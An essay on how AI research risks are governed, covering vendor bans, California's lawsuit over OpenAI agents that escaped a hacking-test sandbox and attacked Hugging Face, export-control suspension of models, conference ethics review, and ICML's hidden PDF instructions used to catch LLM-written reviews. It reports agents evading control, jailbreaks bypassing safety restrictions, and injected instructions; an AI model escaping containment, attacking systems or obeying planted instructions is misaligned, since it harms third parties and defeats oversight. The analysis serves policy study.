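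A dispute in October 2026 shows how a researcher can be banned by mistake. A security researcher who posts as log4j had been reverse engineering a Samsung television, taking its software apart to learn how it works. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering*, a summary of coverage by the news site 404 Media, reports that OpenAI banned some users of its coding tool, Codex, for "cyber abuse", including one who worked on Samsung televisions. An OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" and said the company allowed reverse engineering.

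The researcher got the account back after 11 days, according to the Chinese news report *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (凤凰网, 2026). By then the ban had drawn wide criticism online, and it is unclear whether a formal appeal played any part. The researcher was studying a television, not an OpenAI product, so the case is not evidence that the company was silencing a critic. OpenAI apologised by email for having "incorrectly deactivated" the account. The email did not mention reverse engineering or whether the company's policy had changed, so other researchers could not tell from it whether the same work would get them banned.

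## The case for public law in place of private rules

OpenAI could ban a researcher for taking a television apart, but rival vendors had no similar power over OpenAI. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test environment where OpenAI was measuring how well its experimental models could hack, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a lawsuit described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI needed no grant, conference approval or other company's model for these tests, so of the four gatekeepers, only its suppliers of computing power could have withheld something it needed.

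Advocates of public law regard private rules as a stopgap at best, partly because journals, funders and vendors can bind only the researchers who need them. They also object that these gatekeepers are unelected, can't compel evidence and can drop a rule overnight.

### Evidence, permanence and consent

A state can order a company to answer questions about an experiment, whereas a conference can only ask, and reject the paper if the authors refuse. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. According to Xinhua, Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the figures are right, the public learned of most of these incidents only because the state investigated.

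*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accused OpenAI of responding to a subpoena with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. These are one side's allegations, but they suggest that a state may have to go to court to get what it is entitled to see. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argued after the summer's incidents that companies' voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting and a power to investigate serious cases.

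Private rules can also disappear without a vote or a public hearing. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed the phrase. A legislature can repeal a law too, but it has to do so openly, and voters can punish the members responsible.

In autumn 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked possible bioweapons research, Representative Greg Casar raised the democratic objection to private rules: "We're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction" (Common Dreams). Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator exists. Their bill would create a Cabinet-level department to serve as that regulator, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

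Casar also urged Congress to ban the use of AI to create biological weapons. Making such weapons is already a federal crime, so a ban alone would add little. But federal law does not require vendors to look for such work and stop it. Officials who wrote that requirement would find it as hard as Anthropic did to tell whether a scientist meant harm, but they would have to publish the rule and defend it in court.

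### How the US government came to act through vendors

According to the White House text, the voluntary framework in Trump's June order lets a developer ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model" and give the government access for up to 30 days before other partners get it. The government can then help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability.

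Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department took the much more forceful step of telling Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including the company's employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Commerce did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it probably relied on export-control rules, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The rules let Commerce impose a licence requirement by letter, effective immediately and without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Rozenshtein finds the authority plausible but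 doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak for Fable serious enough to make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow technique that had exposed a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. According to Anthropic, the government's letter did not explain the concern in detail, so outsiders had little basis for judging who was right.

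Commerce ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. A researcher halfway through a study with either model would have lost access to it for nearly three weeks.

According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request, and did not release it broadly until the administration gave what Axios called a "green light" in July. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story, cites two unnamed people who said the administration was now choosing who got the latest models. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve companies' releases.

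In October the legal publication Lawfare ran *The Many Open Questions*, in which Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The government still had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent assessments. But the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the other side of politics, had reached much the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

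An openly mandatory scheme would need statutory authority, and Just Security expects courts to quickly block one that lacks it. Requests to vendors avoid that obstacle as long as the vendors comply. Many supporters of public law see this as a reason to pass a statute, because the government is already exercising the power without published standards. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

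### What California and New York require

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI companies to publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they will prevent catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois has passed a comparable law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

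These laws turn a company's own rules into legal duties. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of departing from its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. Before SB 53, such a departure would have been at most a broken promise, but according to Fortune (2026), it could now violate state law.

The laws contain much less about how to conduct research. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury. Neither law specifies how a company must isolate a dangerous test or requires outside approval before one begins. The university group with the network agent has no duties under either law, because it does not develop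 frontier models. Neither law stops a vendor from suspending an outsider who tests its product.

Some of those involved with SB 53 now want a stronger law. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind it, had first written a broader bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Wiener considers it a mistake that the narrower law did not cover the attack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

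Bonta sued under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. General law can therefore reach research that a specialised statute misses, but only after the damage is done. The fine of $2,500 per violation is small for a company of OpenAI's size, so a court order requiring it to change its practices would probably matter more.

### Turning private rules into law

A middle position keeps the gatekeepers' rules but adds legal force. US protections for human subjects developed this way. In 1966 the Public Health Service began requiring institutions that received its research grants to have a committee review studies on people. In 1974, two years after the press exposed the Tuskegee study, the health department turned its funding policy into regulations and Congress passed the National Research Act. In 1991, fifteen federal departments and agencies adopted the same core rules, known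 as the Common Rule.

Local committees still reviewed the research, but now under a public regulation that their institutions could not relax. The regulation did not cover all private research. The Food and Drug Administration has applied similar rules to drug trials since 1981, whoever pays for them, because companies need its approval to sell the drugs. The gap remains where the government has no such leverage. In its July 2026 policy on risky life-sciences research, the government acknowledged that covering privately funded work would require a statute.

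For AI, the most detailed proposal of this kind is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), large developers would write their own safety frameworks, as in California, but the frameworks would have to meet federal minimum requirements and pass an annual independent audit. The largest companies would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier that could access unredacted records at any time.

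A verifier who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. The company could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so the June letter could not be repeated on those grounds.

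The bill would also make developers report a loss of control, and the summary does not limit this to cases of death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified. However, the bill would override state laws on the same subjects, such as SB 53. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House referred it to committee the day it was introduced in July.

It is uncertain how well auditors could do the job. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a similar blueprint from OpenAI, warned that the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations and audits depended on methods that do not yet exist. Verifiers also have an obvious conflict of interest when the company they audit hires them. The FRONTIER Act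 would require Congress's audit office to report on verifiers' independence each year. An earlier draft law, also summarised by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would have made verifiers immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, which seems likely to make them less careful.

A statute could also create the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues asked companies to adopt. It would bind companies that never volunteered and could protect researchers from prosecution. The summary of the FRONTIER Act includes no such protection. The bill would give the state more power over AI companies without giving outside testers any new rights against them.

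### Slow procedures and dated categories

Opponents say law can't keep up with AI research. An article from AEI, a free-market think tank, argues that government licensing would become a rigid barrier protecting established companies, while industry standards adapt through experience. The human-subjects rules do little to answer the objection about speed, since they took 25 years to develop from a grant policy into the Common Rule.

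Governments can act fast, as the June letter showed, and private or informal rules can be slow, as when NIH's guidelines were frozen for two and a half years. But Commerce gained that speed by skipping the consultation and published reasons that make law attractive. Congress could exempt an AI regulator from some of the usual procedures, though this would sacrifice similar benefits. The FRONTIER Act is meant to avoid this tradeoff by giving officials 180 days to write the basic rules and allowing temporary orders in an emergency.

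The complaint about dated categories is harder to answer. California's definition of a reportable incident did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which happened within seven months of the definition taking effect. The EU's definition may not have covered it either. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm to property, but "property" seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission has tried to fix this mismatch with guidelines.

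The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating large developers as companies, rather than regulating particular models or uses. Such a law would still apply if a company invented a new kind of system, but it would miss a small laboratory with a dangerous idea. The FRONTIER Act has a related weakness. According to its summary, officials could raise the computing-power and spending thresholds at which duties begin, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If smaller and cheaper models became dangerous, Congress might have to amend the law.

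### When the government is the problem

Governments also misuse control over research. The Public Health Service ran the Tuskegee study and continued it for six years after the agency began requiring committee review of the research it funded. The James Madison Institute fears that an administration able to delay an AI company's revenue could extract political concessions, first on safety and then on speech. Political control of grants raises a similar worry.

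The June episode gives this fear some support. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export controls. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to comparable models from other companies. None of this proves retaliation, but without published standards Anthropic would have struggled to show that the government had treated it differently.

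War on the Rocks replies that without a public institution, companies' untested claims determine what happens, which is also a form of capture. It argues for an agency better insulated from industry and politics than the present arrangement. That answers those who would keep the present arrangement, since the government acted against Anthropic without any new law. The argument is weaker for the future, because a statute would give lasting power to every later administration. Time limits and access to a court, as in the FRONTIER Act, would reduce that risk but not remove it.

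A journal can refuse a dangerous paper for any reason, but an American government that banned its publication would have to overcome the First Amendment's protection of speech. The Atomic Energy Act classifies sensitive nuclear research, but a similar scheme for AI papers would probably be challenged in court. The law on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is less settled. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections even if courts never decide that weights are speech.

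## Does conference ethics review change the research?

A conference can reject a harmful paper without a statute or a court order, but AI conferences rarely do. At NeurIPS in 2021, 250 submissions received an ethics review, and the organisers rejected one paper from the main track on ethical grounds. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021), written by the chairs who ran the process, describes the reviews as "educational, not prohibitive". The chairs wanted authors to reflect, so the low number of rejections doesn't mean the process failed. It matters more whether authors change their research after a reviewer objects.

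### From checklist to decision

Authors submitting a paper to NeurIPS fill in a checklist, which in 2021 included a question about whether they had discussed any potential negative societal impacts of their work. Technical reviewers then judge the paper, and any of them can raise an ethics flag by ticking a box and choosing a category, such as privacy or harmful applications. A paper that nobody flags usually gets no ethics review.

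The NeurIPS organisers assign ethics reviewers to each flagged paper. In 2021 they recruited 105, many from outside machine learning, and most flagged papers got two. The organisers ask these reviewers to check whether the concern is valid, look for others that the technical reviewers missed, and judge whether the authors have done enough to reduce the risk.

Ethics reviewers' recommendations are usually only advice, and authors can reply to them. In serious cases, the chairs can reject the paper or accept it on condition that the authors make certain changes. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) point out in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* that no one checks the changes before the conference accepts the paper unless the acceptance is conditional.

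Suppose the university group submits its paper on the network agent and an ethics reviewer recommends giving the working code only to vetted applicants. If the chairs make this a condition, the group has to restrict the code or lose its place at the conference. Otherwise, it can add a paragraph about criminal misuse and still put the code online.

NeurIPS still treats ethics review as advice. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes the ordinary reviews as the "sole decision-making process" for accepting or rejecting papers. The programme committee may reject a paper that grossly violates the conference's code of ethics, but only in "rare situations". When it did so in the past, it gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

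### What authors wrote about harm

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) collected the impact statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020, the year it made them compulsory. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. About 10 per cent of papers effectively opted out, for example by declaring the requirement "not applicable", which the rules allowed for very theoretical work. The opt-out rate was 25 per cent for theory papers and 2 per cent for applications papers.

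Some authors took the task seriously. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. But a survey cited by Ashurst and colleagues found that few authors gave the statement as much as two hours, and nearly half finished it in under an hour.

Authors also tended to emphasise benefits over harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative" and found an average of 4.6 positive words per statement against 3.6 negative ones. They call this a crude measure, since a sentence can describe a benefit without using any of those words. Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 statements and reached a similar conclusion in 2021. Some authors left out negative effects, mentioned them only briefly or denied that there were any. The most common topics were bias (in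 24 per cent of the sample), robustness and privacy.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with the checklist. The chairs explained that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom in how they discussed responsible research. The conference still encouraged authors to discuss negative impacts, but leaving them out was no longer grounds for rejection. The discussion now counted towards the page limit, although NeurIPS allowed an extra page.

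Most authors stopped discussing societal impact. Liu and colleagues searched the papers accepted in 2021 for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768, or 33 per cent. The search could have missed some discussions, but they read a dozen of the remaining papers and found none. The checklist question was evidently much easier to skip than a compulsory section.

The discussions that authors did write were also poor. In a random sample of 231, 11 per cent proposed a way to reduce the harm and 2 per cent described one the authors had carried out. Many authors attributed the problem to malicious users or biased data, which they treated as outside their control. Others argued that their subfield already had the same problem, so their paper introduced no new one.

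Ethics reviewers sometimes accepted the argument that a paper should not be rejected for a risk it shares with other work. One made this point about the possible misuse of an image-generating method. This is fair to the authors, who would otherwise be penalized for a problem that hundreds of others share. But it means that reviewing papers one at a time does little about a line of research that becomes dangerous through many small advances.

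Liu and colleagues also read all 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. About half recommended that authors identify or discuss an issue, and 27 per cent recommended steps to reduce the harm. Two-thirds asked authors to add material, and only 6 per cent asked them to remove any. Reviewers mostly asked for changes to the writing, so it would be unreasonable to expect large changes in the research.

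In one exception, an ethics reviewer objected to the use of Tiny Images, a dataset its creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, and the authors agreed to replace it. Authors who responded to an ethics review were always willing to adopt at least some of its suggestions. However, almost all of these papers had been accepted, and the reviews of 215 rejected papers remained private. Authors whose papers were rejected may have been less cooperative.

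### Flags and rejections at NeurIPS

NeurIPS published figures on ethics flags for 2021 to 2023 but does not appear to have published any since. The 2022 and 2023 figures include the datasets and benchmarks track, where reviewers flag papers much more often than in the main track.

| Year | Submissions | Flagged papers | Serious outcomes that the chairs reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (main track) | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%) | Eight conditional acceptances, one rejection |
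| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 (4.4%) | Four dataset papers recommended for rejection or conditional acceptance |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 (3.8%) | None reported |

All eight conditionally accepted papers eventually appeared. One other paper was rejected because the chairs thought its authors could not make the necessary changes before the final deadline. The datasets track, which joined the process late that year, also rejected one paper partly for ethical reasons.

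The figures for 2022 are less certain. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues counted 500 flagged papers in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (2022), but the conference reported 474 a year later. They recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for four papers in the datasets track but did not report what the track's chairs decided. It is unclear how many papers NeurIPS has rejected on ethical grounds, but the published cases are a tiny fraction of submissions.

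NeurIPS published a draft code of ethics in 2022 and adopted a formal code in 2023. The share of papers flagged for ethics review fell in 2023, including from 25 to 11 per cent in the datasets track. NeurIPS (2023) saw this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but it could also mean that reviewers raised fewer mistaken flags. Luccioni and colleagues had found no apparent ethical issue in 50 of the 81 dataset papers they counted as flagged in 2022.

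Mistaken flags were common in the main track too. In 2022, reviewers flagged 115 papers without choosing a category, and the chairs had to read every one to work out what the problem might be. They found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of them. In 2021, some reviewers used the flag for papers they thought were badly presented.

Late in the 2021 review period, the chairs searched submissions for the names of withdrawn datasets and for topics such as biometric surveillance, and found other papers with ethical problems that no reviewer had flagged.

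An experiment that year showed that whether a paper was flagged depended heavily on who reviewed it. NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees. One flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. In about a quarter of the cases where a paper had two ethics reviewers, they also disagreed on whether there was an ethical issue. In about a third, both thought there was none.

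This inconsistency weakens any deterrent effect flags might have. If a group ignores an objection at one conference, there is a good chance that nobody will raise it at the next. The inconsistency is also an argument against harsher penalties, because a conference that rejected every flagged paper would be punishing many authors for being assigned an unusually strict reviewer.

### What authors changed after an ICLR flag

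Nishi and colleagues studied what happens when authors take a flagged paper elsewhere. They used data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which, unlike NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. From 2021 to 2026, ICLR received 47,893 submissions, and reviewers flagged 2,498. The number flagged rose from 107 in 2022, the first year with public flags, to 1,100 in 2026.

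Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. Nishi and colleagues searched for later versions by authors' names and key terms from the abstracts as well as by title, since authors often rename a paper before resubmitting it. They read 601 likely matches by hand and confirmed 446. For each confirmed match, they found the original objection, compared the relevant parts of the two versions and recorded what had changed.

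In 217 of the 446 cases, nothing relevant to the objection had changed. In another 153, the authors had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a discussion of harm or softening a claim. In the remaining 76, or 17 per cent, they had changed their methods (such as data, models and experiments) or procedures (such as consent, oversight and data release). Some had removed details that identified people, and others had added safety evaluations or obtained approval from an ethics board.

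If the group with the network agent added a paragraph on criminal misuse, that would count as a change of wording. Deciding to give the code only to vetted hospitals would count as a change of procedure, even if the agent stayed the same. The measure therefore defines a change in the research fairly broadly.

Nishi and colleagues then read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, but left those concessions out of the next version. In most of these histories, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern while the others wrote about technical matters, so an author who wanted a better result next time had good reason to concentrate on the technical complaints.

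Nishi and colleagues invited 25 researchers to be interviewed, but only three authors agreed, so they may not be typical. One thought that peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". Another accepted some of the criticism as fair but thought the main objection was about presentation, and cut the disputed material from the paper. The third rewrote the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared peer review to a coin flip.

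The study's largest gap is that it can't detect whether authors abandoned projects because of an ethics flag, which would be the strongest effect a review could have. Nishi and colleagues traced about a quarter of the rejected or withdrawn papers. Some of the rest may have appeared in a form their search missed, but others may have been dropped because of the flag. The study also leaves out flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have made changes before publication.

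The study had no comparison group of unflagged papers. Researchers often add experiments or tidy up their data between submissions, so some of the 76 changes would probably have happened anyway. If the comparisons of the papers are accurate, 17 per cent is best read as an upper limit on how often a flag changed the research among the traced papers, and the true figure could be much lower.

However, a paper may have gone unchanged because the flag was mistaken. If ICLR's reviewers raise mistaken flags as often as those at NeurIPS did, many of the 217 papers may have had nothing to fix. A fairer study would first ask independent experts to judge each flag. Even so, the results suggest that flags do not regularly redirect research, because most authors who resubmitted kept the methods and procedures to which a reviewer had objected.

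### Misuse in papers on hacking agents

Most ethics flags concern matters such as privacy or discrimination. Papers on autonomous hacking agents are a more direct test of whether researchers deal with dangerous uses of their work. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced such agents, 35 from peer-reviewed venues and 19 preprints. The network agent in the running example would have met its criteria.

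The study found that 57 per cent of the papers recognised that someone could misuse the agent, but only 15 per cent reported a concrete measure against misuse. Concrete measures included restricting access to the code, telling a vendor about a newly found flaw, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Counting general security advice as well raised the share from 15 to 33 per cent.

Researchers were much better at protecting their own laboratories. About 91 per cent of the papers described precautions such as isolating the agent from other computers or having a person approve its commands. These precautions help during the experiment but not once a stranger has downloaded the agent. Researchers published their source code for 39 per cent of the papers and, for another 11 per cent, printed the prompts that drove the attacks. Only 7 per cent explicitly withheld or restricted the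 code for security reasons.

In nine papers, the researchers deliberately bypassed a model's safety restrictions, and none mentioned reporting this to the model's developer. They seem to have treated the bypass as a routine step in building the agent, although it might have been the most useful thing for the developer to know.

The audit covers what researchers reported, which may differ from what they did. Some may have kept their code private as a precaution without saying so. The share of papers with some countermeasure rose to 70 per cent under Happe and Cito's most charitable assumptions, including that every unexplained absence of code was deliberate. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on what one assumes about unreported precautions.

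Peer review made no obvious difference. The preprints discussed ethics somewhat more often than the peer-reviewed papers, but they were also more likely to include code or prompts that an attacker could use. All the papers that restricted access to their code were preprints. With so few papers, none of these differences was statistically significant.

### The security conferences' rules for 2026

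Happe and Cito compared the 2026 ethics rules of six leading computer security conferences. All six conferences reserve the right to reject a paper that does not comply, but they differ in what they ask for. In the table, "conditional" means the conference either encourages the item or requires it only for some papers.

| Conference | Ethics section | Weighing of harms and benefits | Measures to reduce harm | Discussion of misuse |
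|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | Conditional |
| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional | Conditional | No specific rule |
| IEEE EuroS&P | No specific rule | Required | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| ACM CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| NDSS | Conditional | Required | Conditional | No specific rule |
| ACM AsiaCCS | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |

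USENIX Security has the most demanding rules. Authors must identify the people their work could affect, weigh the harms and explain why they went ahead. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS cover ethics in one or two sentences, so authors there have to guess what reviewers will consider adequate.

Most of the 54 papers in the audit would have failed USENIX Security's standard. Only 37 per cent had a separate ethics section, and 7 per cent explicitly weighed the harms and stated a decision to proceed. But most of the papers appeared before the 2026 rules, so the audit can't show whether the rules work. Its results could serve as a baseline for comparison with papers from 2027 or 2028.

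Happe and Cito doubt that the gap will close, because authors can satisfy most of the rules by documenting a danger. Even USENIX Security lets authors list the risks they have not reduced. The group with the network agent could admit that criminals might use it, explain that hospitals need it more, and publish the code. Reviewers might still reject the paper, but the rules would not require them to.

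### How conferences punish cheating

Conferences are much tougher on authors and reviewers who break publishing rules. The usual penalty is desk rejection, in which the organisers reject a paper before it completes normal review.

In March 2026 ICML desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of its submissions, because their authors had broken a ban on using large language models (LLMs) to review other papers. Many submissions have a designated author who must review other people's papers in return, and one of ICML's two reviewing policies banned any use of LLMs. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 398 of these designated authors used an LLM after agreeing to the ban.

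The organisers caught reviewers who used LLMs by hiding an instruction in the PDF of every submission. Human readers couldn't see it, but it directed any LLM to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so an honest reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance. Someone then checked each suspect review by hand. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

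The trap was easy to avoid and mainly caught reviewers who gave the whole PDF to an LLM and copied out the answer. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5 per cent of the reviewers under the ban who answered an anonymous survey afterwards admitted using an LLM. It also describes an experiment in which ICML randomly assigned reviewers to either the ban or the more permissive policy. The choice of policy had almost no effect on which papers the conference accepted. The organisers were therefore enforcing a promise reviewers had made, whether or not breaking it had changed any decisions.

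Some scientists object to conferences' use of hidden prompts to catch AI peer reviews, but ICML's integrity chair, Nihar Shah, reported "overwhelming support" for the method among researchers (*Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, The Transmitter, 2026).

Other conferences have also become stricter:

- At NeurIPS in 2025, the chairs reversed decisions in 11 cases because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The main track had 21,575 submissions that year.
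- In November 2025 ICLR announced that it would reject papers with undisclosed extensive use of LLMs or with invented references. It desk-rejected 779 papers for the 2026 conference, about 4 per cent of submissions, though ICLR did not separate invented references from other violations. It also banned members of its community who had used leaked reviewer identities for collusion, threats or harassment.
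- The 2026 NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. The organisers desk-rejected 178 submissions, or 18 per cent, and asked the authors of another 123 to prove that they had complied, according to NeurIPS (2026).

The organisers of the position paper track put the burden of proof on authors, requiring 123 sets of them to produce earlier drafts showing that the ideas were their own, or lose their place. There was no ordinary right of appeal for the 178 rejected papers, even though the case against them relied largely on an automatic detector. By contrast, an author whose paper is flagged for ethics can usually publish it without proving that the danger is under control, provided the technical reviewers like it.

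These figures don't prove that organisers care more about cheating than about harm. AI-written text is probably much more common than dangerous research, and the breach is easier to establish. Organisers can check whether a reference exists, but the harm from a hacking agent depends on what strangers will do with it. Cheating by reviewers also harms the conference directly, because it can no longer rely on its own decisions.

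But the comparison does undermine the excuse that conferences have grown too large to enforce ethics rules. ICML checked the reviews of all its more than 24,000 submissions for signs of LLM use. Organisers can enforce a rule at that scale if they can define a breach precisely and detect it easily. Some ethical rules would meet those conditions, such as a ban on withdrawn datasets, which the NeurIPS chairs were already searching for by keyword in 2021. A rule against dangerous hacking agents would not, because somebody would still have to decide which agents are too dangerous.

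### Earlier review and flags that follow the paper

Some fixes would make the current system more consistent without changing its purpose. Bengio and colleagues recommended better training for reviewers and an automatic search for papers with common ethical problems. Luccioni and colleagues reported a suggestion that reviewers be required to explain each flag, so that ethics reviewers would not have to guess what was wrong.

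Happe and Cito want security conferences to ask authors what they have done to prevent harm and what harm they are still prepared to accept, instead of asking who might suffer it. Researchers would also advise defenders, tell model developers about any safety restrictions they had bypassed, and consider how better models might make their agent more dangerous. Reviewers could check most of this by reading the paper, though an author could still meet the requirement to advise defenders with a few generic sentences.

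Nishi and colleagues propose the more basic change of reviewing ethics before the experiments are complete. Authors would send a conference a short ethics submission while they could still change their data or design, and only those who had sent one could later submit a full paper. At the ethics submission stage, the network group could still decide to build a tool that reports security holes without exploiting them.

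Reviewing projects early makes sense, but the workload could be enormous. NeurIPS struggled to arrange timely ethics reviews for a few hundred papers, and early review would cover every project that might become a paper. Many researchers also don't know which conference they will choose until they have results. The scheme would work better if several conferences recognised each other's early reviews, or if they required them only for certain kinds of work, such as autonomous hacking agents.

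The other main proposal is for ethics flags to follow a paper to its next venue. Authors would confidentially disclose that an earlier reviewer had raised an ethical concern, name its category, and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the objection. An independent ethics reviewer would then reassess the concern. The ordinary reviewers would not learn about the earlier decision, so a mistaken flag should hurt the paper's chances of acceptance less.

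Conferences already share information about people who cheat, but they do nothing similar with concerns about harm. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* page warns that the conference records the names of those who break its rules and may give them to other conferences and journals on request. NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged submissions, and authors choose whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers.

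Disclosure would take far less work than early review, because only papers with a previous flag would need extra attention. It would also remove the advantage authors now gain by resubmitting to reviewers who do not know about the earlier objection. But authors have an obvious reason not to disclose a flag. A venue could check the public record for papers that ICLR had rejected, though for papers rejected by NeurIPS or ICML it would usually need those organisers to share their files. Even with ICLR's open records, Nishi and colleagues had to compare hundreds of papers by hand, because so many authors had changed the title.

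## Can journals and preprint servers contain dangerous results?

A conference that learns of an earlier ethics flag usually accepts the paper, perhaps with conditions, or rejects it. Journals have more options. They can, for example, publish a finding while withholding the working details from most readers, or withdraw a paper years after it appeared. Biologists and cryptographers have tried such measures since the early 1980s, often on results that could do more damage than a typical AI paper.

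### From extra review to retraction

The mildest measure is extra review, in which an editor asks an expert on misuse, such as a biosecurity specialist, to read a paper alongside the ordinary referees. US policy on risky biology now invites journals to do this. A journal can redact a paper, printing the conclusions but leaving out details that a reader would need to repeat the work. Under tiered access, a custodian gives those details to readers it has vetted. A journal can also refuse the paper outright. Retraction is the harshest measure for the authors, because the journal publicly withdraws a published paper, usually because the results are unreliable or the authors broke an ethical rule.

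Suppose the university group sends its paper on the network agent to a journal. The editor might ask a hospital security specialist whether the attack code is too dangerous to publish. Redacting the code would keep it from criminals, but also from hospitals that could use it to test their networks. Under tiered access, the hospitals could apply for it. If the journal rejected the paper, the group could still post everything on its own website. Retraction, the harshest penalty for the group, would do the least to contain the danger, because anyone who wanted the code could have downloaded it by then.

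### Why redaction failed for the bird-flu papers

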